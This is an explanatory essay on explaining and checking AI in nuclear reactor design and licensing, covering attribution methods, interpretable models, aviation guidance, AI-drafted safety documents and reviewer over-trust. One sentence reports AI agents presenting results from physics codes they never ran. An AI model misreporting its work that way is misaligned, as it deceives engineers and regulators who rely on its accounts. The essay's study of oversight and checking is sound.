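A physical explanation can lead a reviewer to accidents that a calculated result alone would give no particular reason to consider. A physics code might show that the fuel peaks at 1,480 °C after the helium stops circulating. The explanation is that the blocks absorb the decay heat and pass it outwards through the vessel wall. A reviewer who knows this will ask what happens if a gap opens between the blocks or if dust insulates the wall.

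A search could also find a core that stays cool through the combined effect of dozens of small features, with no main cause that anyone could name. Such a core might be safe, and American rules don't forbid it. But reviewers would struggle to identify the ways it could fail, so an applicant might do better to submit a core that performs slightly worse but whose cooling an engineer can explain in a paragraph.

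Explaining why a design was chosen is easier than it sounds, even if a neural network proposed the candidates. A physics code can score two cores, so engineers can compare them without knowing how the network arrived at them. "It scored highest" is a true answer, but it raises the question of why a person chose that scoring objective. Explaining the network itself is much harder.

### Dividing up a prediction

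Most methods for explaining an opaque model change its inputs and observe its output, without examining its internal workings. One of the most popular methods uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. They divide a joint gain fairly between players, and in this case the players are the model's inputs.

Suppose a neural network predicts the temperature of helium as it leaves a channel. For a baseline state it predicts 300 °C. In the case that interests the engineer, the power is 30% higher and the flow is a sixth lower. The network predicts 330 °C if only the power changes, 320 °C if only the flow changes, and 340 °C if both do. To find the share due to power, the engineer averages its effect when it changes first and when it changes second, and does the same for flow:

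Power: ½ × [(330 − 300) + (340 − 320)] = 25 °C

Flow: ½ × [(320 − 300) + (340 − 330)] = 15 °C

The shares add up to 40 °C, the whole difference from the baseline, as Shapley values always do. They seem to explain satisfactorily why the helium is hot.

But the network's prediction for the two changes together is 16 °C too low. If the helium enters at 200 °C, it warms by 100 °C in the baseline state. This rise is proportional to the power and inversely proportional to the flow, so raising the power by 30% multiplies it by 1.3, and cutting the flow by a sixth multiplies it by 1.2. The network predicts the effect of each separate change correctly, but together they should give a rise of 100 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 156 °C and an outlet temperature of 356 °C.

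The figures of 25 and 15 don't reveal this error, because they are calculated only from the network's own predictions. An engineer could have spotted it in the original four predictions, where the two changes together added 40 °C, less than the 50 °C total they added separately. The heat balance requires them to add more than 50 °C together. The shortfall was the only physically impossible feature of the predictions, and averaging hid it.

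The shares also depend on the baseline. If the engineer starts from the state with the higher power, the network's prediction rises by only 10 °C, and the method attributes all of the rise to flow. Both attributions are correct, but they explain changes from different starting states. The method also needs a great many predictions when there are many inputs. An exact attribution for the 81 radii of the Oak Ridge core would involve about 2.4 × 10²⁴ combinations, so programs estimate the shares from a sample. Some of those combinations would be shapes unlike anything in the training data, for which the network's predictions are unreliable.

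Another common method, LIME, fits a simple model to the opaque model's predictions around one case. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to this whole approach. If the simple model matched the opaque one perfectly, nobody would need the opaque one. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

A simple model may make the same predictions as the model it is meant to explain, but for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

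The same mistake is easy to make with a reactor. If designers always put the widest channels where the core produces most heat, a simple model could predict high temperatures quite well from channel width alone. An engineer who took that model as an explanation would narrow the channels to cool the fuel, which would make it hotter. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and that is a fair name for Shapley values too.

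### Testing whether an explanation is true

Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model does. They can change the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes more than when they change other inputs. They can also train a model on artificial data generated from a known rule and check whether the explanation method recovers that rule. For a method that highlights parts of an image, they can replace the network's trained weights with random ones. If the highlighted areas hardly change, the highlighting depends little on what the network learned.

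Rudin shows a related failure. A method highlighted the parts of a photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky", and then the parts that supported "transverse flute". The two pictures looked almost the same. She complains that many researchers demonstrate such methods only on the correct label, so they would never notice the problem.

Unlike a loan or parole model, a surrogate for a physics code can be tested against the code itself. The engineer can raise the power by 1% in both and compare the results. In the helium example, the outlet temperature in the code would rise by about 1.6 °C. If it rose by only 1 °C in the surrogate, the surrogate would be faulty, regardless of any explanation of it. Repeating this test for each important input takes a few dozen runs of the code and is probably more useful than any attribution.

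Attributions are still good at exposing certain faults. Rudin describes a medical neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She accepts that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this. A network that inspects radiographs of reactor welds could make a similar mistake by learning the markings that one X-ray machine leaves on its films. If an attribution highlights the corner of the film instead of the weld, the developers have good reason to reject the network. If it highlights the weld every time, it shows only which part of the image the network uses, and the network may still classify the weld wrongly.

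### Models that people can read

Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes uses instead of trying to explain opaque ones. What people can follow depends on the field, so she doesn't offer a single definition of interpretability. Usually an interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, or is constrained to match what experts already know. For a reactor model, developers could require that the predicted fuel temperature never falls when the power rises and everything else stays the same.

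Rudin's main claim is that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, at least when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful quantities. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending, but on data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team improved performance much more by reading its models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them.

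Symbolic regression is a way to get a readable model of a physical quantity. A program tries many formulas built from simple operations, such as multiplication and powers, and looks for a short one that fits the measurements. It can score each formula by

error + λ × number of terms

where λ is the extra error that an engineer will accept to remove one term. Rudin uses the same kind of score for lists of rules. If λ is 0.1 percentage points, a formula with five terms and an error of 6% scores 6.5, while one with 12 terms and an error of 5.5% scores 6.7. Lower is better, so the program keeps the shorter formula.

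Engineers can read such a formula as they read the older correlations, but it may still be wrong outside the range of the data. The expressions 1 + x and eˣ are both short, and they agree to within 0.5% for x between 0 and 0.1, so measurements in that range might not distinguish them. But at x = 3, the first gives 4 and the second about 20.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (NR-T-1.26, September 2025) describes deep neural networks as highly accurate but hard to interpret, and says that there is often a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is closer to Rudin's position than it seems, because she denies only that the trade-off is inevitable. In image recognition, she accepts that deep learning has large advantages and that interpretability is harder to define,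 but she thinks developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

So her argument is strongest for a model such as one that predicts critical heat flux from about five physical quantities, and much weaker for one that examines weld radiographs or a surrogate that predicts temperatures throughout a core. Her examples also come mainly from courts, hospitals and banks, where nobody has a physics code to check an individual prediction. An engineer who can check a prediction independently has less need to understand how the model made it.

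Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version of this rule would require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Nuclear regulators could easily adopt the milder version. An applicant with a neural network for critical heat flux would also fit a short formula to the same rod-bundle tests and report both errors. If the standard deviation were 5% for the network and 5.2% for the formula, the network would be hard to justify. If the formula's were 10%, the applicant could point to the extra power that the network allows, and the remaining question would be whether the network's 5% holds in real fuel.

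Interpretable models take more work to build, as Rudin admits. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computing problem, and an expert in the field has to decide what counts as readable. The extra work is a serious obstacle for a small company with messy data, but it seems minor next to the cost of a reactor.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model has far too many fitted numbers for anyone to replace it with a short formula. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers instead look for the parts of a network that do a particular job and then interfere with them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (Lee, 2025) applied this approach to Gemma, a small language model from Google.

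Lee, at Hanyang University in South Korea, used another language model to write 1,304 questions and answers from technical documents about boiling-water reactors. He trained Gemma on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. The training method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Lee then compared the activity of individual neurons (units that each output one number) in the last layer of one type before and after training. He picked the six neurons whose average activity had changed most and set their outputs to zero while the model answered the test questions.

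He scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with a reference answer. The original model scored 0.027 and the trained one 0.150. With all six neurons silenced, the trained model's score fell to 0.139. Silencing them one at a time had even less effect: silencing one made no difference, and silencing another raised the score slightly, to 0.152.

Lee concludes that the model's expertise lies in a circuit of neurons working together, and that engineers could trace it to a small, verifiable set. Silencing all six neurons lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, so they do contribute something. But the drop was only 0.011, about 9% of the 0.123 that training had added, so most of the gain must lie elsewhere. Lee also doesn't report the effect of silencing six random neurons, so it is hard to say how special these six are.

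Lee acknowledges that BLEU doesn't measure whether an answer is true, which makes the result even harder to interpret. An answer with "above" where the reference has "below" could score well and be dangerous. The trained model's answers were also shorter, averaging 23 words against 71, and part of the higher score may reflect a more suitable style.

Lee gives each neuron a role based on a few answers. He suggests that one neuron encodes the logic of procedures, because silencing it led the model to give a nonsensical answer about when operators should switch from emergency procedures to severe-accident guidelines. The hypothesis is reasonable and could be tested on a hundred such questions, but one bad answer can't establish it.

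As Lee points out, the method has an advantage over Shapley values and LIME. He changed the inside of the model and observed the effect, which could have shown his explanation to be false. He hopes that plants could eventually record the normal activity of important circuits and watch for deviations. He cites the quality assurance rules in Appendix B as a motive, reading them as requiring full traceability of a system's logic. This reading is more plausible for software that runs in a plant than for a design tool, since Appendix B lets engineers verify a design by a separate calculation or a test. Even a complete map of Gemma's neurons wouldn't show whether a core Gemma proposed could sustain a chain reaction.

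Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but an applicant shouldn't offer this text as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for ONR, asks whether such text shows the rationale for a decision or only adds traceability. One reason for doubt is that the Korean agents tried to present results from codes they had never run. Engineers can still use the written reasoning as a list of claims to check.

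### Should good performance be enough?

The Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project brings together regulators, operators and technology companies to work through imagined uses of AI. Regulators from Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Spain and the United States support it. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants in the first cycle concluded that explainable AI is essential to a safety justification but not enough where a failure could seriously affect safety. They wanted both defence in depth and AI systems that "show their working" in a form people can measure and audit.

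Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how fixed rules or a physics model could confirm an AI's output, or how the AI could provide a second opinion on a conventional analysis. The project's participants insisted most strongly on diverse and redundant barriers when they considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits.

Their case was a program that monitors live plant data for anomalies. Operators may have to act on its warnings quickly, so they need to know what set off an alarm. A core design, by contrast, stays the same while engineers spend a year checking it. The finding that explainability is insufficient therefore applies at least as strongly to design, but the finding that it is essential may not, if "explainability" means an account of the model. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) lists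 design oversight and safety case development among the subjects for later cycles, which run until September 2027, so the project may address this directly.

Others argue that evidence of performance should be enough. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and regulators still approve drugs mainly because trials show that they work. On this view, a regulator that demanded an explanation would reject reliable models that nobody can explain and might accept bad ones with plausible explanations.

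The comparison with drugs also shows a weakness in the view. A trial can include thousands of patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug. Nobody can build thousands of reactors and watch for failures, and the tests of a new core may not resemble the accidents that matter. An explanation of the model adds little where tests cover the intended conditions. Where they don't, the applicant needs a reason to think the test results still apply. Physics can provide that reason, for instance by showing that the same process controls the temperature in both the tested and untested conditions. An attribution only describes what the model does with its inputs, so it can't show that the results still apply.

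Ibrahim and Lim (2025) come fairly close to the performance view in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*. They trained a reinforcement-learning controller to adjust a simulated pressurised-water reactor as demand on the electricity grid changed. They set pass-or-fail limits in advance, such as spending no time in an unsafe state, and a single violation in any severe test scenario would disqualify a controller. The learned controller passed, while two well-tuned conventional controllers each broke a limit in some of the hardest cases.

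This is a clear and demanding test, and it compares the learned controller with strong alternatives. But the simulated plant uses point kinetics, which treats the power of the whole core as a single number, so it can't reveal a hot spot. Ibrahim and Lim also ran each scenario only once, with fixed starting conditions and no random disturbances. Anyone can reproduce the results exactly, which makes them easy to audit, but they don't show how the controller would handle a disturbance that isn't on the list. Even Ibrahim and Lim include a package of explanations, because they think regulators need to know why a controller acted as it did near a safety limit.

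The IAEA report contains parts of both positions. It describes regulation that sets safety outcomes without prescribing the technology, which favours evidence of performance. It also says that explainability usually takes priority over predictive accuracy in safety-critical uses. It leaves the developer to match the level of explainability to the application. The report isn't a consensus of the agency's member states.

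In a safety case, it can make sense to choose a more explainable model even if it is less accurate, because a known error mostly costs money. Suppose the limit on fuel temperature is 1,600 °C, and engineers must allow 40 °C for error in a readable model or 10 °C in an opaque one. Predicted peaks could then reach 1,560 °C with the readable model and 1,590 °C with the opaque one. By choosing the readable model, the applicant gives up 30 °C of allowable predicted temperature but gets a model that reviewers can examine for physical mistakes. This makes sense only if engineers have measured the 40 °C error properly, because a readable model with an unknown error is no safer than an opaque one.

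The same IAEA report adds that anyone using an explanation method to support a safety claim should understand how the method works and what its output implies about performance. In the helium example, an applicant who presented the shares of 25 °C and 15 °C as evidence that 340 °C was correct would fail this test.

### How aviation grades explanations

European aviation has worked out in more detail who needs which explanations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes operational explainability, for the people who use a system, from development explainability, for the people who build it. Electronics Era's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in safety critical systems* adds regulators as an audience and notes that users don't usually want details of a model's internals. A pilot needs a usable reason within seconds, while a developer who needs to know why a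 network fails in fog can spend a month finding out.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency also adjusts its requirements to how much authority an AI system has and how badly a failure would affect safety. An AI system that sorts maintenance reports would therefore need less assurance than one that makes decisions in flight.

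The part on tools is the most useful for reactor design. EASA says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. American nuclear engineers already have much the same choice, since they can verify a program in advance or verify each result. EASA's approach also implies that an optimiser may need no explanation of its internals if all its designs go through independent physics codes and tests.

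EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning also covers surrogate models. On top of its general requirements for learned models, EASA wants the applicant to record the reference model's accuracy so that others can judge the surrogate that imitates it. This added requirement concerns accuracy rather than explanation. The paper is stricter about changes to systems already in service. Several of its explainability objectives apply again even when a developer only moves an approved model to different hardware.

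Explanations of an AI-designed reactor core would be for the engineers who check the design, the regulator and the people who may want to change the plant decades later. They all have time to study an explanation, and most of their questions are about the coolant channel rather than the program that proposed it. A reactor core has no equivalent of a pilot who needs an explanation during use, because a coolant channel doesn't make decisions. The aviation framework is also unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and published a draft of its next concept paper in June 2026, and a second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules.

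### Matching the explanation to the use

Adelard suggests grading AI by how much a failure would affect safety and how easily people would detect it. A failure with a significant effect on safety carries a medium risk if it is detectable and a high risk if it isn't. Adelard designed the scheme for control systems in running plants, but it also works for design tools. If an optimiser proposes a core that overheats, an independent physics code will probably show it. If a surrogate model gives too low a temperature and the applicant uses that figure as evidence, people may not notice until the fuel fails. So the same neural network can move from medium to high risk when engineers stop checking its results.

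Drafting tools vary in a similar way, because a mistake in a safety limit may be harmful, unlike one in a chapter's layout. ANS's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* reports that the tool in the Department of Energy's test needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range.

In the table below, existing rules are binding requirements in the United States or Britain and apply to the plant and its safety case whether or not anyone used AI. Published guidance includes non-binding reports from nuclear and aviation bodies. The last column contains inferences from both.

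| Role of AI | Severity if it fails | Existing rule | Published guidance | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser proposes a part with no safety function | Low | Nothing specific to AI | Explanation in proportion to the risk | A note of the objective and of who chose the design |
| Optimiser proposes a safety-related part, and engineers check it independently | Medium, because the checks can catch a bad design | Physical explanation; in Britain, also the reason for the choice | In aviation, the tool may need no qualification | A full history of the search, but no explanation of the optimiser's internals |
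| Surrogate ranks candidates, and a physics code checks the winner | Low to medium | Physical explanation of the winner | In aviation, the accuracy of the surrogate and of the model it imitates | The surrogate's error near the winning design; attributions only to look for faults |
| Learned model supplies evidence where the margin is large | Medium | Evidence that supports the safety claim | Explainability that suits the application | The tested range, the measured error and the accuracy of the best readable alternative |
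| Learned model supplies the main evidence that a safety limit holds | High | Evidence that supports the safety claim | Explainability, plus independent confirmation and defence in depth | A physical reason for any use outside the tests, or a new test |
| Language-model agent sets up and runs physics codes | High, unless someone repeats the important runs | Named people responsible for the work, and an independent design check | Robust verification of the output | An automatic log of every run, without relying on the agent's own account |
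| Drafting tool writes safety documents | Low for layout, high for safety limits | Review and approval by authorised people | Explanation in proportion to the risk | A source for every number, and a statement of whether it is a limit or an operating value |

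## Human review of AI-written safety documents

When an AI drafting tool gives a source for every number, a reviewer can check any one of them in a few minutes. But the reviewer may stop checking after 200 pages in which every number was right. American and British applicants both rely on qualified people to approve their safety documents, and this approval protects the public only if those people would have noticed a serious mistake.

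### The Gordian test

In a one-day drafting test in March 2026, the US Department of Energy (2026) used Everstar's tool Gordian to turn a preliminary safety analysis for a high-temperature gas reactor into 208 pages equivalent to part of an NRC licence application. The analysis was in the form the department requires before it authorises a demonstration reactor. The department estimated that a team would take four to six weeks to write these pages.

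The 208 pages were a single chapter, according to ANS, and the reactor is a generic design that exists only for studies. Gordian searches the source documents for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes text with citations. Experts wrote the source documents, as well as the instructions that specified what each section needed and required the model to cite its sources.

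According to the department, one expert then examined the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, though Everstar (2026) mentions "expert reviewers". The department praised the draft's quality, rigour and depth in its announcement. But its spokesperson gave ANS a more modest and probably more useful assessment, that the reviewer had found the draft consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first version that engineers expect to correct.

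Gordian has trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges, which is a serious weakness. For example, a hypothetical reactor's helium might normally leave the core at 700 to 750 °C and must never exceed 850 °C. If a draft gave 850 °C as the top of the operating range, operators could run the plant with no margin. Checking only that each number in the draft matches one in the source would not catch the error.

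The department's announcement doesn't give the number of errors, their severity or the time the expert spent on the review. It also doesn't compare Gordian's chapter with one people wrote from the same documents. The test therefore showed how fast Gordian can write, but not how long an applicant would need to produce a correct chapter. The department is developing a scoring method for Gordian's performance and plans a pilot using approved safety analyses from willing companies.

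Later evidence is limited. When NuScale Power extended Gordian across its business in November 2026, it said a pilot had "yielded efficiency gains" but published no figures for time saved or errors found.

### What experts found in another AI draft

Idaho National Laboratory has been more open about mistakes. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a test facility at the laboratory. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in May 2024, because the government computing service had not yet approved a newer generation of models.

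Nuclear safety analysts who read the draft chapter estimated that starting from it would halve the work of writing the document, though they did not run a timed comparison. They also found many errors. The draft gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the facility can host reactors of no more than 20 megawatts. It described an emergency core cooling system and control by boric acid, neither of which the reactor had. It also contained parts of the AI agents' conversations with each other.

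The team also had two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, write one section from the same prompt. Both gave the design document's limit on leakage from the containment building, 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, while the Microsoft tool gave 10,500. Across four measures of quality, Claude averaged 5 out of 5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5. One section is a small sample, but the results suggest that some of the Microsoft tool's errors came from using an old model.

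GPT-5.2's draft still left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down. A reviewer could have checked every sentence against the sources without discovering this, because that check covers only what the draft says. To catch an omission, the reviewer needs a list of what the section should contain, preferably made before reading the draft.

The Microsoft tool's settings also affected what it wrote. When the team let the tool retrieve passages that matched the request by only 20%, the text described features such as secondary control centres. Many nuclear sites have these, but the project's own documents did not clearly support including them. An applicant would therefore need to record the search settings along with the draft.

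### The case for drafting tools

Much of a licence application repeats facts from other documents in a prescribed form, and people make mistakes in this work too. A program can search a whole set of documents for every mention of a leak rate and list any that disagree. Gordian flagged missing and inconsistent information in its sources, and the department's spokesperson told ANS that such problems might otherwise go unnoticed through several rounds of human review. Catching them could make plants safer as well as quicker to license. But the department hasn't said how many of the flagged problems were real, or how many Gordian missed.

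Supporters also want experts to spend less time drafting documents. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that he uses AI every day and that it drafts regulatory and safety documents in a fraction of the usual time, which leaves his team more time to develop and test safety measures. He estimated that AI gets the work "between 70 and 90%" of the way, and said the expert then has to examine it and is responsible for it.

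That division of labour works well if the expert can see which 10 to 30% needs work. The expert can easily spot an unfinished paragraph, but not a wrong leak rate in a finished one.

TerraPower, which is building the sodium-cooled Natrium reactor in Wyoming, uses AI to check its plans and designs and to handle paperwork such as NRC permits more efficiently, its founder, Bill Gates, said on a tour of the site. His remarks don't show whether the AI checks add to the engineers' own or replace some of them. Additional checks should find more errors, provided that the engineers keep checking as carefully as before.

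Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming, leads a project with the Idaho laboratory in which a language model will link established programs, move data between them and catch common errors. Her group tests its AI tools on calculations whose answers it already knows. This is good practice, but it justifies trust only in similar calculations.

### The objection that documents are not the purpose

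In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the companies promoting AI tools for writing safety documents have misunderstood licensing. In their view, the documents are meant to ensure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. Engineers gain this understanding by working out what could go wrong, comparing possible designs and explaining why the result is safe. If a company uses AI to generate the explanation, it could produce the document without its engineers gaining that understanding.

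Guerra and Khlaaf cite an example from a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to describe an image from a nuclear plant's renewal application. They point out that nobody who needed such help would be qualified to work on licensing.

They also doubt that language models are accurate enough. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude each scored below 50% on short factual questions, and contrast this with the 95 to 99% reliability they say people expect of nuclear systems. They warn that even the smallest licensing mistake can have catastrophic consequences.

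This part of their case is weaker. The models in that test answered from memory, whereas Gordian and the Idaho tool look up passages in documents. The reliability of a safety system is also different from the share of true sentences in a report. Defence in depth should keep most single mistakes from causing a disaster, although a wrong safety limit can weaken several layers at once.

Guerra and Khlaaf's argument is stronger when they cite a NASA literature review by Graydon and Lehman (2025), which found no studies of how automation affects the performance of people who supervise the writing or assessment of safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman concluded that language models change what people do in this work rather than replacing them, and that the change might "set the human up to fail".

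The strength of the objection that engineers lose understanding when AI drafts safety documents depends on which document the AI writes. Supporters of drafting tools can reasonably point to the Department of Energy's description of its approach, in which experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. In the Gordian test, people had done the safety analysis before the tool rewrote it, and an engineer learns little from moving a finished analysis into another agency's format. That answer fails when a tool writes the first version of a hazard analysis, because perhaps nobody has thought the hazards through.

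It may be hard to limit AI to the easier documents. Samantha Fowler, a Wyoming resident who researches nuclear development in her own time, asked Cowboy State Daily what would stop reliance on AI from spreading once people depended on it for smaller things. Everstar has said that licensing is its first phase and that it is already preparing tools for design and manufacturing.

### How many errors a review leaves

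Suppose that each of Gordian's 208 pages contains ten statements that someone could check, or 2,080 in all. Without a published error rate, assume that 1% of them are wrong, which is about 21. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors finds about 17 and leaves about four:

2,080 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 4.2

Whether a human team should accept four remaining errors in 208 pages depends on which errors they are. If one error in ten concerns a safety limit, and those errors are no easier to spot than the rest, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the four is a wrong limit. At the same rate, an application 50 times as long would contain about 200 remaining errors, including about 20 wrong limits.

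If it takes three minutes to open a source, find the passage and compare it with the draft, checking all 2,080 statements takes 104 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. A reviewer finishing in an eight-hour day would have less than 14 seconds per statement. The tool could still save a lot of work, because four people writing for four weeks spend about 640 hours, but a carefully reviewed chapter can't be ready in a day.

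A more accurate tool may not leave fewer errors after review. If a better model gets only 0.2% of statements wrong, a reviewer who still catches 80% of errors misses fewer than one on average. But if long runs of correct statements have made the reviewer careless, and they now catch only 20%, about 3.3 errors remain, almost as many as before.

### Experiments on over-trust

Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) summarizes the evidence for it and applies that evidence to nuclear safety reviews. Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, so the concern extends beyond the industry's critics.

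The best controlled experiments are in medicine. In a randomised study from 2023, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases with help from an AI model. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model explained its answers, the drop was still 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Explanations therefore didn't reliably help clinicians notice that the model was wrong.

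On these figures, a model that was sometimes accurate and sometimes biased would help on average only if it was accurate in at least 72 to 80% of cases. A good drafting tool should easily meet that threshold. The average is less reassuring for an unfamiliar reactor, though, because the tool is most likely to be wrong about the features that make the design unusual. The Idaho draft contained this kind of error, listing a small reactor's power as that of a typical large one.

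Help from AI can also be very valuable. In a 2025 trial, GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy on a chest pain case from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. The danger is wrong advice. In an older experiment, trainee doctors read heart traces with 57% accuracy, but only 48% when a computer gave them deliberately wrong interpretations. In several other studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated advice 6 to 11% of the time.

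Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to prevent it. In one research programme, pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so in the simulator. Experts are generally less vulnerable than novices but, according to Stein's sources, make the same kinds of error.

None of these people were reviewing a nuclear safety case, and Stein acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce because few organisations review safety cases with AI yet. Nuclear reviewers have months rather than seconds, must write down their reasons, and work in several layers. These conditions should help, but perhaps less than people expect. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. Reviewers can also form habits over months of work, and an afternoon-long experiment can't measure how carefully someone reads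 after two years of accepting good drafts.

A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant ten errors in a chapter, give it to experienced nuclear reviewers, tell half of them that an AI tool had drafted and checked it, and compare how many errors each half found. Twenty reviewers in each half would probably be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%.

### When similar models draft and check

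A company might add an AI checker to make up for tired reviewers. The Department of Energy plans a "reviewing agent" that will compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance. NuScale is using Gordian in both licensing and quality assurance, two jobs that companies normally separate so that staff in one can catch mistakes made in the other.

A language model that checks a safety document may catch fewer errors than its test scores suggest if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that drafted the document. The two models may have been trained on much the same text, so both may accept a plausible but incorrect figure, such as 600 megawatts for the power of a gas-cooled reactor. If they also use the same search software, both may miss the page that gives the correct figure.

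If the checker catches 90% of errors in tests and its mistakes are unrelated to the drafter's, it would leave about two of the 21 errors, and a person who catches 80% of those would leave 0.4 on average. But if half of the 21 errors come from misreadings that the checker shares, it would catch none of those and 90% of the others, leaving about 11.6. A person who still catches 80% would leave about 2.3. A person who trusts the checker and catches only half would leave about 5.8, more than the four or so that would remain after a careful human review with no checker.

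An error can also spread between plants. In August 2026, the company Atomic Canyon and several industry groups planned to announce that an AI assistant for searching plant documents was available across the American fleet, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). If that assistant consistently misread one kind of table, many plants could act on the same mistake. Regulators have warned about this kind of problem, called common-cause failure.

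The regulator should be the last independent check, so its own AI tools matter too. The NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, told a workshop in September 2026 that the agency uses Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house tool called SimplifAI. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the NRC is exploring AI for licensing, rulemaking and inspections, and that a new AI strategy is due within months. Carusone wants staff to learn how to validate and challenge AI output, and when human judgement must prevail.

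In an interview with Hall in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, Paolo Picca, innovation lead at Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, described three internal trials of language models. One simplifies ONR's guidance, another preserves the knowledge of inspectors who may retire, and the third helps inspectors find key information in safety cases more quickly. Inspectors will continue to make the regulatory decisions.

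A search tool influences an inspector's decision by affecting what the inspector reads. If an applicant's model left out the protection system, ONR's tool would have no passage about it to show. The inspector would have to notice the omission, and would be more likely to notice it after reading the whole chapter than after reading selected passages.

FedScoop lists the NRC among the collaborators in the Gordian test, although the Department of Energy's announcement names only Microsoft, Everstar and two national laboratories. Regulators who have worked with a tool may well ask better questions about it, but they also need to be able to review an application without it.

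### Review under a deadline

The 18-month deadline in Executive Order 14300 applies to the NRC, but drafting tools mostly speed up the applicant's work. A company that can write 208 pages in a day can also answer a reviewer's question with 200 more, which NRC staff then have to read.

Fewer people may be available to review these documents. FedScoop reported that the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 full-time NRC employees. Staff are already leaving faster than normal, and Commissioner Crowell warned Congress that those who remain will at some point have more work than they can do.

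Supporters of faster licensing reply that the traditional process is slow and expensive, and that the order requires a decision, not an approval. The NRC could in principle refuse an application that its staff had no time to check, but it would probably find this hard if the government wanted the project.

The NRC is also making it easier to use the kind of document that Gordian converted. National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes draft guidance on reusing safety material from a Department of Energy authorisation in an NRC application. To avoid having several agencies review the same content, the NRC could adjust the depth of its review for features that the department had already examined.

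This makes sense only if the two documents agree. If a tool changed a leak rate from 5,500 to 10,500 during the conversion, the department would have reviewed the first number, and the NRC might look only briefly at the second. The NRC could reduce this risk with little effort by asking applicants to automatically compare every number in the two documents and explain each difference.

### Making a signature meaningful

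The best protection against over-trusting the AI is to have reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. Stein recommends this for conclusions that matter for safety, but not for every use of AI, because it takes a lot of time. A reviewer would work out the leak limit from the original documents, for example, or recalculate a temperature. If 100 of the 2,080 statements gave safety limits and each took half an hour to check, this would add 50 hours. The reviewer could also list the systems the chapter should describe before reading it, and so discover that one was missing.

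Managers can measure how well people review by planting errors in a draft without telling reviewers where they are. Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors and 17 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft originally contained about 21 real errors (17 ÷ 0.8), so about four remain. This estimate is rough, because finding 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so anywhere from about one to 13 real errors could remain.

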